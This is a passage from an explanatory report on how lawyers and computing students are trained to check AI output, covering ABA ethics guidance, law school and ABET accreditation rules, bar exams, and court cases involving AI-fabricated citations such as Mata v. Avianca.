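| Confidentiality | 1.6 | Get the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from its inputs and might reveal them |
| Communication | 1.4 | Tell clients who ask about AI use, and consult them if its output will influence a significant decision |
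| Honesty in court | 3.1, 3.3 and 8.4(c) | Check citations, facts and arguments before filing, and correct any errors |
| Supervision | 5.1 and 5.3 | Set a policy on AI, and train lawyers and other staff to follow it |
| Fees | 1.5 | Charge only for time actually spent, and usually not for time spent learning to use AI |

Competence comes closest to the oversight skills that lawmakers and researchers ask for. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI product they are using and must keep that understanding up to date, but they need not become experts in AI. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer looking for ideas for an argument can check less than one about to file a brief.

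The committee says a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts need not read them all, provided they have already compared the tool's summaries with the originals on a smaller set and found them accurate. It does not say how small that set may be. Suppose the lawyer checks 30 of 1,000 contracts at random and finds no mistakes in the summaries. The tool's error rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/30)), which would mean nearly 100 bad summaries. To rule out an error rate above 1% at the same confidence level, the lawyer would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes. A law school could teach this in an hour, and it would be more useful than another warning that AI makes things up.

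Of the six duties, only the duty of supervision requires lawyers to train others. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and support staff comply. The committee suggests training on how the tools work, their limits, the ethical issues and the safe handling of data. It sets no required hours or test, so a firm might satisfy the duty with a video, much as a European employer could satisfy the AI Act's duty on AI literacy. The duty also does little for sole practitioners, who have no supervisor.

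Reviewing a junior lawyer's work may become harder too. A partner reading an associate's draft might not know which passages a language model wrote, and can no longer take a polished paragraph as evidence that the associate understood the case.

The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary bodies often consult the ABA's opinions when they interpret their own rules. These bodies tend to act after a mistake has come to light, usually because a court has found fabricated citations in a filing. A lawyer who never checks AI output for mistakes is therefore unlikely to face discipline until one is discovered.

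### What the accreditation standards require

None of the council's main standards on what law schools teach and assess names AI. In the ABA's 2017–18 edition, Standard 302 requires graduates to be competent in legal knowledge, ethical responsibilities, skills such as analysis, research and writing, and "other professional skills" that each school chooses. The council has since revised the standard but kept these minimum outcomes, according to *What Do the New ABA Standards on Learning Outcomes and Assessment Mean* by Susannah Pollvogt, who advises schools for the Law School Admission Council.

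Standard 303, which covers the curriculum, requires every student to take a course in professional responsibility, complete supervised writing in the first year and again later, and earn at least six credits in experiential courses such as legal clinics and simulations. A school could teach students to check AI output in any of these, or in none.

Standard 314 requires law schools to use both formative assessment, which gives students feedback while they are learning, and summative assessment, which measures what they have learned by the end. Every first-year course must now include at least one formative assessment. Schools may choose their own methods, according to *New ABA Standard 314 on Assessment of Student Learning* on the legal blog Indisputably.

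These standards could still considerably strengthen AI training at a school that wanted it. Under the revised Standard 302, the outcomes for each course must be specific and measurable, and all sections of a required course must share the same minimum outcomes. Standard 315 makes schools evaluate whether their teaching achieves those outcomes, and Standard 204 makes them report on it when inspectors visit. If a school adopted "find the errors in an AI-drafted memo" as an outcome of first-year legal writing, it would have to teach this to every first-year student and keep checking whether the teaching worked.

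The medical schools' accreditor named AI in a rule but did not require schools to measure whether students can catch an AI system's errors. The law schools' accreditor has a better system for measuring what students can do but has not applied it to AI.

Enforcement is also slow and not yet fully in place. Inspectors visit every ten years. Pollvogt expected them to start enforcing the new standards in August 2026 (*What Law Schools Should be Thinking About*), but now gives 2027–28 as the start for Standard 302 (*Why It's Important to Work Backwards from Assessment to Learning Outcomes*). Pollvogt also finds that many schools write learning outcomes nobody can measure, such as having students "develop a love of the law". "Use AI responsibly" would be unmeasurable too until the school decided what a responsible student does with a wrong answer from AI.

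Adding a new requirement is harder still. When the council proposed doubling the experiential credits, it received 343 pages of comments, and 52 deans signed a letter asking it to slow down, according to the ABA Journal. The council delayed the earliest start from 2030 to 2032. It later made experiential learning part of a general review of its standards, which the ABA Journal describes as partly a response to calls to reduce the burden on schools.

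### What schools teach by choice

At least five law schools have made AI teaching compulsory for first-year students. Case Western Reserve University in Ohio was the first, according to the National Law Review's *The Law School Deans Driving AI Innovation in Legal Education* (2026). In 2025 the university launched Introduction to AI and the Law, a certification course developed with the company Wickard.ai. Students practise with legal AI tools and learn how language models work, how to prompt them and use them in legal research, and what the ethical rules and new regulations require.

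In 2026 the school added "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code. Each student had to pick a real problem in legal practice and build a prototype to address it. They made tools that track court rules, check citations, automate billing and help with jury selection. Paul Rose, the dean, wants students to learn the strengths and limits of such tools by designing them.

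Building a prototype is more demanding than a lecture, because a student who builds a citation checker has to think about what makes a citation wrong. But most law students can't read code, so they are supervising work they could not do themselves. A court-rule tracker may look finished and still get one deadline in 20 wrong. Students would learn more about oversight if another team tested each prototype on court deadlines with known correct dates, and if the grade depended partly on the errors the builders had missed.

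Mississippi Christian University requires a boot camp and a certification exam, and Suffolk University in Boston has added a generative AI track to its required first-year skills course. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas and Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles planned to start requiring courses in autumn 2026. These descriptions come largely from the schools' deans and don't cover whether students became better at catching errors.

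Boston University offers an optional certificate that aims to train students in the ethical use of AI and prepare them for firms that use research platforms such as Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. It was due to start in autumn 2026, according to Tipping the Scales' *Texas and Florida Scale Back ABA's Law School Accreditation Role*, which excerpts a report in the student newspaper. Timothy Duncan, who directs the programme, stresses that lawyers will have to work "much more quickly and efficiently". That may well be true, but working fast also tempts people to skip the checking. The students who sign up are probably those already interested in AI, so an employer cannot assume that other Boston graduates have learned the same things.

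Nobody has good figures on how common AI teaching is in law schools. In a survey that an ABA task force published in 2024, 55% of responding schools offered a class devoted to AI, and 83% gave students some opportunity to learn to use AI tools. But only 29 of the nearly 200 accredited schools responded, and schools that taught AI were probably more likely to respond. If 16 of the 29 had a class, the share among all schools could have been from about 8% to 93%, depending on how many of the other schools had one. The survey also predates Case Western's compulsory AI courses.

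Several deans worry about what students will fail to learn if they rely on AI. Darby Dickerson of Southwestern warns that AI output can be "fluent, confident, and wrong", and that students may depend on it before they have the judgement to supervise it. Failing to develop a skill in this way is called never-skilling, and medical residents risk it too. Leah Chan Grinvald of the Nevada law school worries in particular about reading, because a student who always gets a quick summary may never learn to work through a long judgment.

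The University of Chicago Law School has gone furthest in planning for this. After consulting law firms, alumni, students and others, it decided that students must learn both to think without AI and to use it, according to its *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026). The school is therefore developing assessments that students cannot pass by having AI do the work, and has added an AI module to first-year research and writing. Like doctors who commit to a diagnosis before consulting AI, students who have already found the relevant cases themselves are better placed to notice what an AI-drafted memo has missed.

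### The bar examination

The NextGen bar exam, which some states first gave in July 2026, was a good opportunity to test this. The National Conference of Bar Examiners wrote it to replace an older exam that critics thought relied too much on memorization. Maryland, Missouri, Oregon and Washington were among the states due to give it first, and many others plan to switch by 2028. The nine-hour exam tests legal knowledge and practical skills, including research, writing, client counselling and negotiation.

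The examiners' published list of skills does not include checking AI output, and candidates work without AI. The examination does test several skills a lawyer needs to check AI output, such as reading a statute closely and judging whether a case supports an argument.

Examiners could test the missing skill without giving candidates a chatbot. In some tasks, candidates already receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources. The file could include a memo by a language model that cites those sources, mostly correctly, and candidates could mark which statements to keep and which to change. They would lose marks for rejecting a sound argument as well as for accepting a bad one. Giving every candidate in a sitting the same memo would make scores easier to compare than if each had questioned a live system.

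Law schools would notice if the NextGen bar examination included questions on AI. Pollvogt suggests that schools evaluating their programmes look at how well courses prepare students for that examination. The separate conduct test, which nearly every state requires, could also include questions on AI, but correct answers would show only that candidates know they have a duty to check AI output.

Most states require lawyers to take continuing education after admission. Since 2017, Florida has required three hours of technology training every three years, and New York requires an hour on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection every two years. Neither rule makes training in AI compulsory, though a course on AI can count towards Florida's three hours.

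### Who could make AI training compulsory?

The accrediting council would be the obvious choice, because most states require a degree from a school it has approved. Schools also have reason to fear it: Daniel Thies, the council's outgoing chair, says in *What Is the Future of Law School Accreditation?* (Conway, 2026) that over about a decade, nine schools closed or lost accreditation after the council acted against them. During that period, he says, some schools were admitting students with little chance of passing the bar.

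But the council may be about to lose its federal recognition. On 21 August 2026, Education Department staff published an 86-page report accusing it of breaking federal requirements in nearly 30 ways (Blake, 2026, *ED Threatens ABA's Ability to Accredit Law Schools*). One of their main arguments is that the council is not independent enough of the wider ABA, according to Higher Ed Dive. The council says it complies with the law. A federal advisory committee deadlocked over the question in September and declined to take a position the next day (Law360, *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue*).

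The department has until 23 December to decide, according to Wisevoter's *Education Department Weighs Rescinding ABA Accreditor Status* (2026). If it withdraws recognition, affected schools would have 18 months to find another federally recognised accreditor, and law schools currently have no other. Only a little over a dozen schools rely on the council for access to federal student aid, because the rest belong to universities that have their own accreditors. Higher education groups warn in *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) that student veterans could lose their education benefits at every law school.

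The effect on licensing would depend on the wording of each state's rule. A rule that names the ABA would keep the council's standards in force until the state changed it. Under a rule that refers to a federally recognised accreditor, graduates might not qualify until a new accreditor was recognised or the state amended the rule.

In January 2026 the supreme courts of Texas and Florida stopped requiring bar applicants to have a degree from an ABA-accredited law school. Texas is setting up its own list of approved schools, and Florida will accept graduates of schools accredited by other recognised bodies. Ohio and Tennessee have been reviewing their rules too.

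The Texas court could make AI training a condition for being on its list. But it has promised "simple, objective, and ideologically neutral criteria", and a minimum number of hours would fit that description more easily than evidence that students can catch errors. In Florida, schools may eventually be able to choose between accreditors, and an accreditor that needs their business has little reason to require a course that its rivals don't. David Barker, an assistant secretary of education, argues that accreditors can impose their own politics on schools because they lack competition. AI training is hardly a partisan cause, but the Federal Trade Commission has also blamed the ABA's standards for the high cost of legal education, as Salkin and Rosenblum report, and another compulsory course would add to that cost.

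The council is reducing its requirements. It repealed its diversity standard in September, according to TaxProf Blog's *ABA Council Repeals Diversity Standard*. Hill (2026) reports in *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements* that on 13 November the council dropped the rule that full-time faculty teach nearly all first-year classes and reduced the number of credits students must earn in person. The council seems unlikely to add an AI requirement while it is trying to keep its recognition.

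State courts could more simply put the requirement on bar applicants. New York already makes most of them do 50 hours of unpaid legal work and take an online course on the state's law. A court could add an exercise in checking AI drafts, with a pass mark. The requirement would cover graduates of every school, including foreign ones, and would stay in force whatever happens to the council. It would apply in only one state, but many students don't know where they will practise, so schools that send a lot of graduates to New York or Texas would probably prepare all their students for it.

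The drawback would be more variation between states. Salkin and Rosenblum worry that students will have to choose a school based on where they want to practise, because one state may not accept a degree that another does. Separate AI requirements would add to that problem if each state wrote its own syllabus, but much less if states accepted one another's results, as many already do with bar examination scores.

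### England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most lawyers in England and Wales, can influence what future solicitors learn through a national exam, without relying on law schools. It has been phasing in this two-part exam, the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, since 2021. The first part tests legal knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the second tests skills such as research, drafting, interviewing and advocacy. Candidates also need a degree or equivalent in any subject and two years of qualifying work experience. Barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court, have a separate regulator and route to qualification.

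The SRA could add a task on checking AI drafts to the second part, which would test every candidate on it without any university changing its degree. Candidates' two years of work experience also give them a chance to practise under supervision, which American law graduates may never get. However, the solicitor who signs off that experience confirms only that the candidate had the opportunity to develop the required skills, and does not have to judge whether they did. The SRA abolished compulsory annual training hours in 2016, so qualified solicitors now decide for themselves what further training they need.

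## Fabricated citations in court: failures of checking and the training that followed

Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before Formal Opinion 512 applied that duty to AI or any law school taught a course on the subject. A legal argument relies on authorities, mostly earlier court decisions, and the lawyer who signs a filing vouches for them. Since 2023, courts in dozens of countries have caught people citing decisions that a language model made up. Judges often explain publicly who failed to check and why, so these cases provide an unusually detailed record of professionals overseeing AI badly.

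### How a made-up case gets into a brief

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a fixed format of party names, volume, series, page, court and year, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. It can also cite a real case but misdescribe it, often in the direction the user's question suggested.

Many legal research tools try to prevent fabricated citations with retrieval, in which they search a library of real documents and give the model the results. The model can still misreport those documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions have probably improved.

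A proper check has four steps.

| Step | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | The case does not exist | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, which ChatGPT invented |
| Read it | The quotation is not in it | Words about an air travel treaty attributed to a real Supreme Court decision |
| Confirm that it supports the point | The case is about something else | In re Rimstat, a real decision on lawyers' misconduct, cited on bankruptcy |
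| Confirm that it is still good law | A later court overturned it | A real decision that a higher court has set aside |

The first step takes seconds. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Commercial services called citators help with the last step by tracking which decisions later courts have overturned. Someone has to read the case for the two steps in between.

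### Mata v. Avianca

The first three examples in the table come from Mata v. Avianca, the first case of this kind to become widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine.

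Judge P. Kevin Castel quotes the prompts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, then for more cases. He did not ask for opposing cases in any of the quoted prompts. He looked up Varghese, could not find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to access.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not open any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they found did not support the argument. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.

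The court then ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The Varghese excerpt began as one person's wrongful death claim, turned into another person's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. Anyone who read the first few paragraphs would have seen that something was wrong. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether the Varghese case was real, and the answer was yes.

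Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He found bad faith mainly in what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up promptly. Even the lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then caught the mistake.

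### Ayinde and the limits of guidance

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two such cases together, and Dame Victoria Sharp gave its judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first case, a lawyer in a claim against a London council had cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. In the second case, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done partly with AI, without verifying it (Burges Salmon, *Professional conduct and AI*). The court referred that solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority but decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer.

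Legal regulators had already issued guidance on AI, but the court held that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient", according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025). It asked the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Inns of Court to consider urgently what else they should do. As New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports, the court also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the partners of law firms to take "practical and effective measures", and courts in future cases will ask whether they have done so.

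This makes the people who organise training partly answerable for its results. It leaves open what counts as effective, so a firm could reasonably think a compulsory course with recorded attendance would be enough.

### A firm that had trained its lawyers

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, had a course like that. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks whether they have done so. The modules warn about invented cases, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to a letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

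An emergency motion that the firm filed in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, Legal Cheek reports. The firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy. A second review also missed the errors, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Earlier that year, Boies Schiller had apologised for missing AI errors by a lawyer at a firm it was working with.

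One bad motion does not prove that the training was useless, because nobody outside the firm knows how many errors its lawyers have caught. But the firm could verify only that its lawyers had finished the modules. That is little evidence that they would check citations in an emergency, just as practising a procedure did not ensure that the Air France pilots used it.

### What the count includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin does not try to count every fake citation, so the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed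 and errors that lawyers caught before filing.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, whom training for lawyers would not reach. Another 587 involved lawyers. An entry may record only a warning, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers make up a smaller share of the British cases collected by the barrister Matthew Lee, at 18 of 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Neither collection gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

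The quarterly total fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Some of that 19% fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Mukunda counted 1,333 entries in April, but subtracting the later quarters from November's total leaves about 1,400 decisions from before April. Charlotin must have added dozens of those after Mukunda's count, and he will probably add to the recent quarters too.

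Fabricated citations are the most common type of error in the database, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to December 2025. They are also the easiest to prove, because a judge can confirm in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer misdescribed it. The database therefore probably undercounts misdescribed cases.

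### Who failed to check

The first failure is always the author's, but in most of these cases a second person could have stopped the filing. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and the solicitor in Al-Haroun trusted his client. In a New Mexico immigration case described by Thomson Reuters, a lawyer had hired a freelance attorney to do the research. Each of these lawyers trusted a person, not necessarily a machine, and assumed that the person had checked the citations, so a course on the dangers of AI might not have made them more careful.

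A second review loses most of its benefit when the reviewer assumes the author has checked the citations. Suppose an author catches 90% of fake citations and a reviewer catches 90% of the rest, so 1% get through. If the reviewer only corrects the grammar, 10% get through. A firm can avoid this by requiring a named person to open every source and record having done so.

Opposing lawyers caught the errors in Mata and at Sullivan & Cromwell. They have a strong motive to look, but their clients pay for the search, and some lawyers don't look at all. Courts have begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot the other side's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). This check is weaker still if both sides depend on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that, in one case from June 2026, a judge removed the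 lawyers after finding that both sides had used it.

The court is the last check. In Mata, Judge Castel searched for the cited cases only after Avianca had questioned them. Judges have limited time to check citations, particularly when neither side questions them.

Lawyers also fail at correcting errors after someone has pointed them out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, in which a lawyer "corrected" fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. If a fake case was the only support for an argument, the lawyer has to find real support or drop the argument. Training exercises usually end when the student finds the error, but they should continue until the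 student has repaired the brief.

### Penalties and ordered courses

Most penalties are small. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among American entries that involve a lawyer and record a dollar amount. The largest, about $110,000, came in an Oregon case in which lawyers had deleted fake citations but kept the statements of law that depended on them. Some courts go beyond fines. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. That court and others have indicated that a prompt admission would have reduced the penalty, which gives lawyers a reason to learn to report failures.

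Judges can also order training. In Gauthier v. Goodyear (2024), a federal judge in Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 and required a course on generative AI. Castel considered ordering training in Mata, but the firm had already arranged a compulsory course for its lawyers, and he thought more would be redundant. He also expected the publicity and the lawyers' remorse to prevent a repeat.

Nobody seems to have measured whether such courses work. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite courses, ethics opinions and court orders on AI use. That is weak evidence against the courses, since lawyers' use of AI was growing at the same time.

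Tracking who gets caught again would not show whether a course works either. Suppose 5% of sanctioned lawyers reoffended and a course halved that figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 lawyers who took the course and 900 who did not, which is more than all the American lawyers in the database. Testing lawyers on a brief with planted errors before and after the course would be much easier.

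Courts can also require citations to be checked at filing. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special certification for AI but decided against it. A signature can remind a lawyer to check, but LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury without checking the cases it cited.

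### Experiments with law students

Lawyers put up with this risk because AI makes them faster, and newer systems also improve their work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained most.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval. The 127 students, from the law schools of Michigan and Minnesota, each did six realistic tasks, such as emailing a client, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The researchers randomised which tool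 went with which task.

Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved quality on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose significantly on five tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

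Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some fabricated material, while those using Vincent produced about as much of it as students working without AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports fewer fabrications with Vincent than without AI, but vLex makes Vincent. Students working without AI also made some of these errors, so a checking routine is worth having for human work too.

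Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a follow-up study in April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI. They tested whether using AI early in a piece of legal work leaves students with a poorer understanding later. They found no such effect among about 100 second- and third-year students, and AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz credits AI with helping students understand the legal framework.

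This is some reassurance about never-skilling, but these students had already spent at least a year learning to read cases. A student who relies on AI from the first week might turn out differently. Neither trial compared students who had learned to verify sources with students who had not, so the trials show what the tools can do but not how best to train the people who use them.

### Errors that a citation check misses

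Even a perfect citation check would not have fixed the argument in Mata. ChatGPT's first answer, given before it cited any cases, was that the time limit depends on the law of the country where the claimant sues. American courts have generally held the opposite, that the Montreal Convention is meant to make the limit uniform. A lawyer who knew the field would have noticed this at once, but Schwartz had asked ChatGPT partly because he was unfamiliar with it.

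Newer models still make such errors. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases cited in a brief with these flaws can all be real, accurately quoted and still good law, so only someone who knows the client's position and the earlier filings can tell that the brief is bad.

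A new lawyer can learn to verify citations in an afternoon, and a paralegal or a program can do part of the checking. Judging whether an argument helps the client takes years of practice, much of it spent on the research and drafting that firms now give to AI.

### Will better tools solve the problem?

Charlotin thinks hallucinations are mostly a technical issue and attributes the recent decline largely to better models. He also doubts that they were ever a major problem. Lee expected in early 2025 that better technology would soon make fake citations insignificant, but writes that he was wrong. Tools made for lawyers have not ended the problem either. In April 2026 another federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that products from trusted legal companies still carry the risk of such errors.

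Very low error rates still add up. If a tool gets one citation in 1,000 wrong, a brief with 30 citations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰). A firm that relied on the tool for 1,000 such briefs a year would file about 30 with errors.

Reviewing a very accurate system can add more errors than it removes, but looking up a citation carries little of that risk because the lawyer only has to check whether the case is there. A database may lack an obscure decision, so a lawyer who can't find a case should look elsewhere before deleting the citation. The lookup is also easy to automate, and in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider having courts run it on filings.

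Fabricated cases may therefore become rare in court within a few years. Misdescribed cases and bad arguments will be harder to eliminate, because detecting them takes legal judgement. Courses that concentrate on fake cases should already be spending more time having lawyers read real cases and decide whether they support the argument.

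## Computing degrees: AI in accreditation criteria

A court can fine or suspend a lawyer who files AI output without checking it, but nobody has that power over most programmers, because they need no licence. The organisation that writes licensing examinations for American engineers introduced one for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and it ended in 2019. For many programmers, accreditation of their degree is the only outside check on their training, and it is voluntary for universities.

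ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, is considering two rules on AI. The first would require students on AI degrees to evaluate the systems they build. The second would cover every accredited computing degree but require only "responsible use".

### What ABET accredits

According to ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027*, ABET accredits individual degree programmes, not departments or universities, and reviews them only when the university asks. Its criteria are minimum standards, so a degree is either accredited or not. A computing commission carries out the reviews. CSAB, a body set up by the professional societies ACM and IEEE Computer Society, leads the work on the criteria. A group of ABET delegates has the final vote on them.

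General criteria apply to every computing degree, while programme criteria apply only to degrees with certain words in their titles, such as "cybersecurity" or "data science". A university that teaches AI as a specialisation within a computer science degree could therefore avoid the criteria for AI degrees.

Both sets of criteria contain student outcomes, which are things graduates must be able to do, and curriculum topics. Universities have to assess the outcomes, but ABET's *Proposed CAC Criteria Changes* (2016) explains that they need only teach the topics. A phrase about AI is therefore much weaker in a topic than in an outcome. Even the outcomes don't guarantee that each graduate has the skill, because universities assess how well students achieve them as a group.

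Universities can give up ABET accreditation if it demands too much. Tufts University withdrew its computer science degree from accreditation after concluding that alumni, students and faculty did not think it was necessary. Many highly respected computer science programmes are not accredited, according to Tufts Student Life, and the faculty expected withdrawal to give them more freedom over the curriculum. Medical schools can't give up accreditation, because their graduates need licences.

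### The criteria for AI degrees

The computing commission approved criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning in July 2026. The delegates were due to take the final vote on 6 November, and CSAB (2026) expected them to approve the criteria for use from autumn 2027.

The wording improved during the year of public comment. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2025) required graduates to be able to "design and implement" AI-based solutions to complex problems. The 2026 version changed this to "design, implement, and evaluate." Universities would have to assess these abilities because they are a student outcome.

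The new version also adds security to the topic of ethical and responsible AI, and introduces "AI/MLOps", the work of deploying AI models and keeping them running reliably. This work normally includes watching for a decline in performance, so it comes close to monitoring over many cases. Students must also take at least nine credit hours of mathematics and statistics, including statistical inference, which they would need to tell a real decline from chance variation.

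These are mainly skills for building AI systems. A graduate could evaluate a model very well on test data without having to decide whether to accept one of its outputs, a decision that radiologists and benefits officials make routinely. But builders also decide what overseers can see and whether they can stop the system. The criteria do not specifically require students to design for human oversight, although a teacher could include it under responsible AI.

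### "Responsible use" for every computing degree

The second proposal would affect far more students. The general criteria already require every computing degree to cover the techniques, skills and tools necessary for computing practice. The proposal would add the words "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to that requirement.

The commission also approved this in July 2026, but only for public comment. The delegates had to agree in November before it could be released, and CSAB gives autumn 2027 as the date for final action.

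"Use" could mean using a coding assistant, building AI into a product, or both. The existing requirement suggests that students would at least have to do something with AI. *Establishing ABET Accreditation Criteria for Data Science* (Blair, Jones and colleagues, 2021) says that this requirement emphasises hands-on practice, and gives debugging and machine learning tools as examples. The medical schools' rule on AI also calls for experience, but requires only that students understand appropriate use.

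"Responsible" is harder to interpret. One university might teach students to test every AI-written function, while another might teach them to acknowledge AI help and keep confidential code out of a chatbot. Both could reasonably say they had covered responsible use. Neither would have to assess it, because the phrase is in the list of topics.

| Oversight skill | Proposed rule for every computing degree | Proposed criteria for AI degrees |
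|---|---|---|
| Doing the task unaided | Not mentioned | Programming is a required topic, but not programming without AI |
| Knowing the system's limits | Possibly, under "responsible" | Yes, through machine learning and evaluation |
| Spotting errors | Possibly, under "responsible" | Partly, through evaluation |
| Judging when to rely on it | Possibly, under "responsible" | Not mentioned |
| Intervening | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
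| Reporting failures | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring over many cases | Not mentioned | Partly, through AI/MLOps |

An outcome already in force may do more for oversight than the new phrase. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires every graduate to be able to "design, implement, and evaluate a computing-based solution", and universities must assess this. A program written by a coding assistant is a computing-based solution, so a department could have students evaluate one and count the results towards the outcome. But the outcome does not set how much of the design and implementation students must do themselves.

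### An earlier proposal that failed

ABET's criteria do not require a computer science degree to cover AI. According to CSAB, the delegates released a proposal in October 2024 that would have required "substantial coverage" of it. CSAB's board dropped the proposal in February 2025 after reading the public feedback, less than four months into the planned year of comment. The delegates formally removed it in October 2025.

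Universities may have objected to the whole package of changes rather than to AI in particular. The text in ABET's *2025-2026 Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* would also have required substantial coverage of software engineering and some exposure to specialised platforms, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing. A short-staffed department could have welcomed the AI requirement and still opposed the package. Adding a few words about AI to a requirement that universities already meet should attract less opposition.

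Several subjects in the failed proposal have the same or nearly the same names as areas in *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), a voluntary competency framework for universities from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. CS2023 sets out 270 hours of core teaching for every computer science student, including 12 on AI, up from 10 in the 2013 edition. Students who specialise in AI get another 18.

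The 12 core hours include lessons on how machine learning works, why developers must test a model on data it was not trained on, and AI's effects on society. This background helps students understand a system's limits. Work on CS2023 began in 2021, before ChatGPT. CS2023 does discuss generative AI, but the core hours mostly treat AI as something students study and build. They do not teach students to check a coding assistant's work, which many of them will do daily at work.

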